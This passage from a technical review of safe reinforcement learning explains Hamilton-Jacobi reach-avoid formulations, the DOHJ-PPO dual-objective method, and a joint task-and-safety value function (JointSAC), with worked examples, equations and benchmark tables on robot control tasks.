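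That guarantee holds for exact solutions. When a neural network approximates the solution, Hsu and colleagues treat the learned policy as untrusted and have a supervisor check its plans against a model of the system's motion.

A reach-avoid objective doesn't require the system to stay safe after it reaches the target. Suppose the target is a line 10 metres from a wall, and a car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. A car that crosses the line at 20 metres per second meets the objective, even though it needs 25 metres to stop.

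### Staying safe after arrival, and reaching two targets

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, fix this by changing what counts as reaching the target. If $V_{\text{safe}}$ is the undiscounted safety value function, their equation for reaching a target and staying safe for ever is

$$V(s) = \min\Big(g(s),\ \max\big(\min(\ell(s), V_{\text{safe}}(s)),\ \max_a V(s')\big)\Big).$$

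The agent gets credit for reaching the target only to the extent that it can stay safe afterwards. In the example, the car must now cross the line at no more than about 12.6 metres per second.

For two targets with margins $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, let $V_1(s)$ and $V_2(s)$ be the highest values of each margin that the agent can reach from $s$. Reaching one target then counts only as much as the agent can still achieve at the other:

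$$V(s) = \max\Big(\min(\ell_1(s), V_2(s)),\ \min(\ell_2(s), V_1(s)),\ \max_a V(s')\Big)$$

The agent needs some memory even without randomness. In a corridor with a target at each end, a fixed policy that depends only on position always turns the same way in the middle, so it can't visit both ends. Sharpless and colleagues prove that for this problem, the agent only has to remember its best score so far on each target. If it must reach one target and stay safe throughout, it needs to remember its best target margin and its lowest safety margin so far.

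The DOHJ-PPO algorithm learns the component values and the combined value at the same time. It starts some of the components' practice runs in states that the combined policy visits, so that it learns to stay safe in places relevant to the task.

DOHJ-PPO was compared with ten other methods on a hopping robot, a simulated F16 aircraft, a wheeled robot among hazards and a half-cheetah, with 1,000 test runs for each method and task. It ranked first or second in every task at achieving both objectives. Most of the other methods often achieved one objective but rarely both.

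When random noise up to a moderate level disturbed the half-cheetah, DOHJ-PPO's best success rate at reaching a target and staying safe was 8% to 22% ahead of the next method's. At the highest noise level, all methods did equally badly. With two targets, its lead was above 30% in all but one setting, where it was above 15%. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they provide little evidence about a typical run. Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge that changing the order of averaging and taking a minimum can change the result, and that they have no guarantee for random environments.

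### A single value for task and safety

Reach-avoid suits tasks with a clear target, but many tasks reward an agent continuously, for instance for running fast. Rao and colleagues' joint value function covers these by capping the task value at the safety value. Without disturbances or random outcomes, their equation is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min(r, g) + \gamma \min\Big(r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\Big).$$

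Here $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is the discounted safety value of the agent's current policy, not of the safest possible policy, so its discounted safety equation uses the policy's next action instead of the best one.

The scale of the safety margin matters a great deal. The table shows the smaller of the task value and the safety value for three actions, ignoring discounting, before and after multiplying the margin by $K = 10$.

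| Action | Task value | Safety value | Score, $K = 1$ | Score, $K = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and safe | 50 | 8 | 8 | **50** |
| Slow and very safe | 20 | 15 | **15** | 20 |
| Unsafe shortcut | 90 | −1 | −1 | −10 |

Without scaling, the agent takes the slow route because the cap hides the difference in task value. With $K = 10$, the cap affects only the unsafe action, and the agent takes the best safe route.

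Rao and colleagues prove that a large enough $K$ leads to the best return among safe policies. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a sufficient value is

$$K^* = \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that the safe policies the method may settle on have anywhere in the safe set. With rewards up to 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, $K^*$ is 110 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,010 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This is the penalty problem again, because the designer needs a large number that depends on the discount and the dynamics. Rao and colleagues say that a large $K$ can make training unstable, and that in practice designers have to tune it by trial and error. Their convergence proof also covers only finite tables of values and assumes that learning has already come close to values that produce a safe policy.

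They tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated walking, running and balancing tasks while an adversary disturbed the robot. Each result averages 1,500 test runs, 300 for each of five training runs. The comparison included a safety filter and three methods that limit expected cost, with the limit set to zero. The table gives average reward, with average cost in brackets, for five of the tasks. It leaves out PCPO, a cost-limiting method that earned less than JointSAC on every task.

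| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lag | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Ant, speed limit v0 | 941 (0.00) | 674 (0.05) | 113 (0.89) | 1,252 (0.12) |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit v0 | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| Walker, speed limit v1 | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 1,178 (1.52) | 433 (0.60) |

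JointSAC had the highest reward on six of the 11 tasks, and its average cost never exceeded 0.03. It earned more than the safety filter on every task except balancing a pendulum, where both were almost perfect. On the four other tasks where another method earned more, that method had a higher cost. The cost of 152.87 probably reflects one bad training run, since its standard deviation of 341 is about what a single failure among five runs would produce.

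The filter's low rewards are surprising because a perfect filter wouldn't reduce the best return that a safe policy can achieve. The difference could come from errors in the learned safety values, from a task policy that ignores safety, or from both.

PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag are the closest methods in this comparison to a large penalty, because a cost limit of zero makes their multipliers keep growing. Their uneven results support the view that such penalties are hard to train with. But Nangue Tasse and colleagues' agents also learned with a growing penalty, and they failed much less often than agents trained with a similar cost-limiting method. How a program sets the penalty may therefore matter as much as the choice between a penalty and a minimum, but neither experiment compared the two directly.
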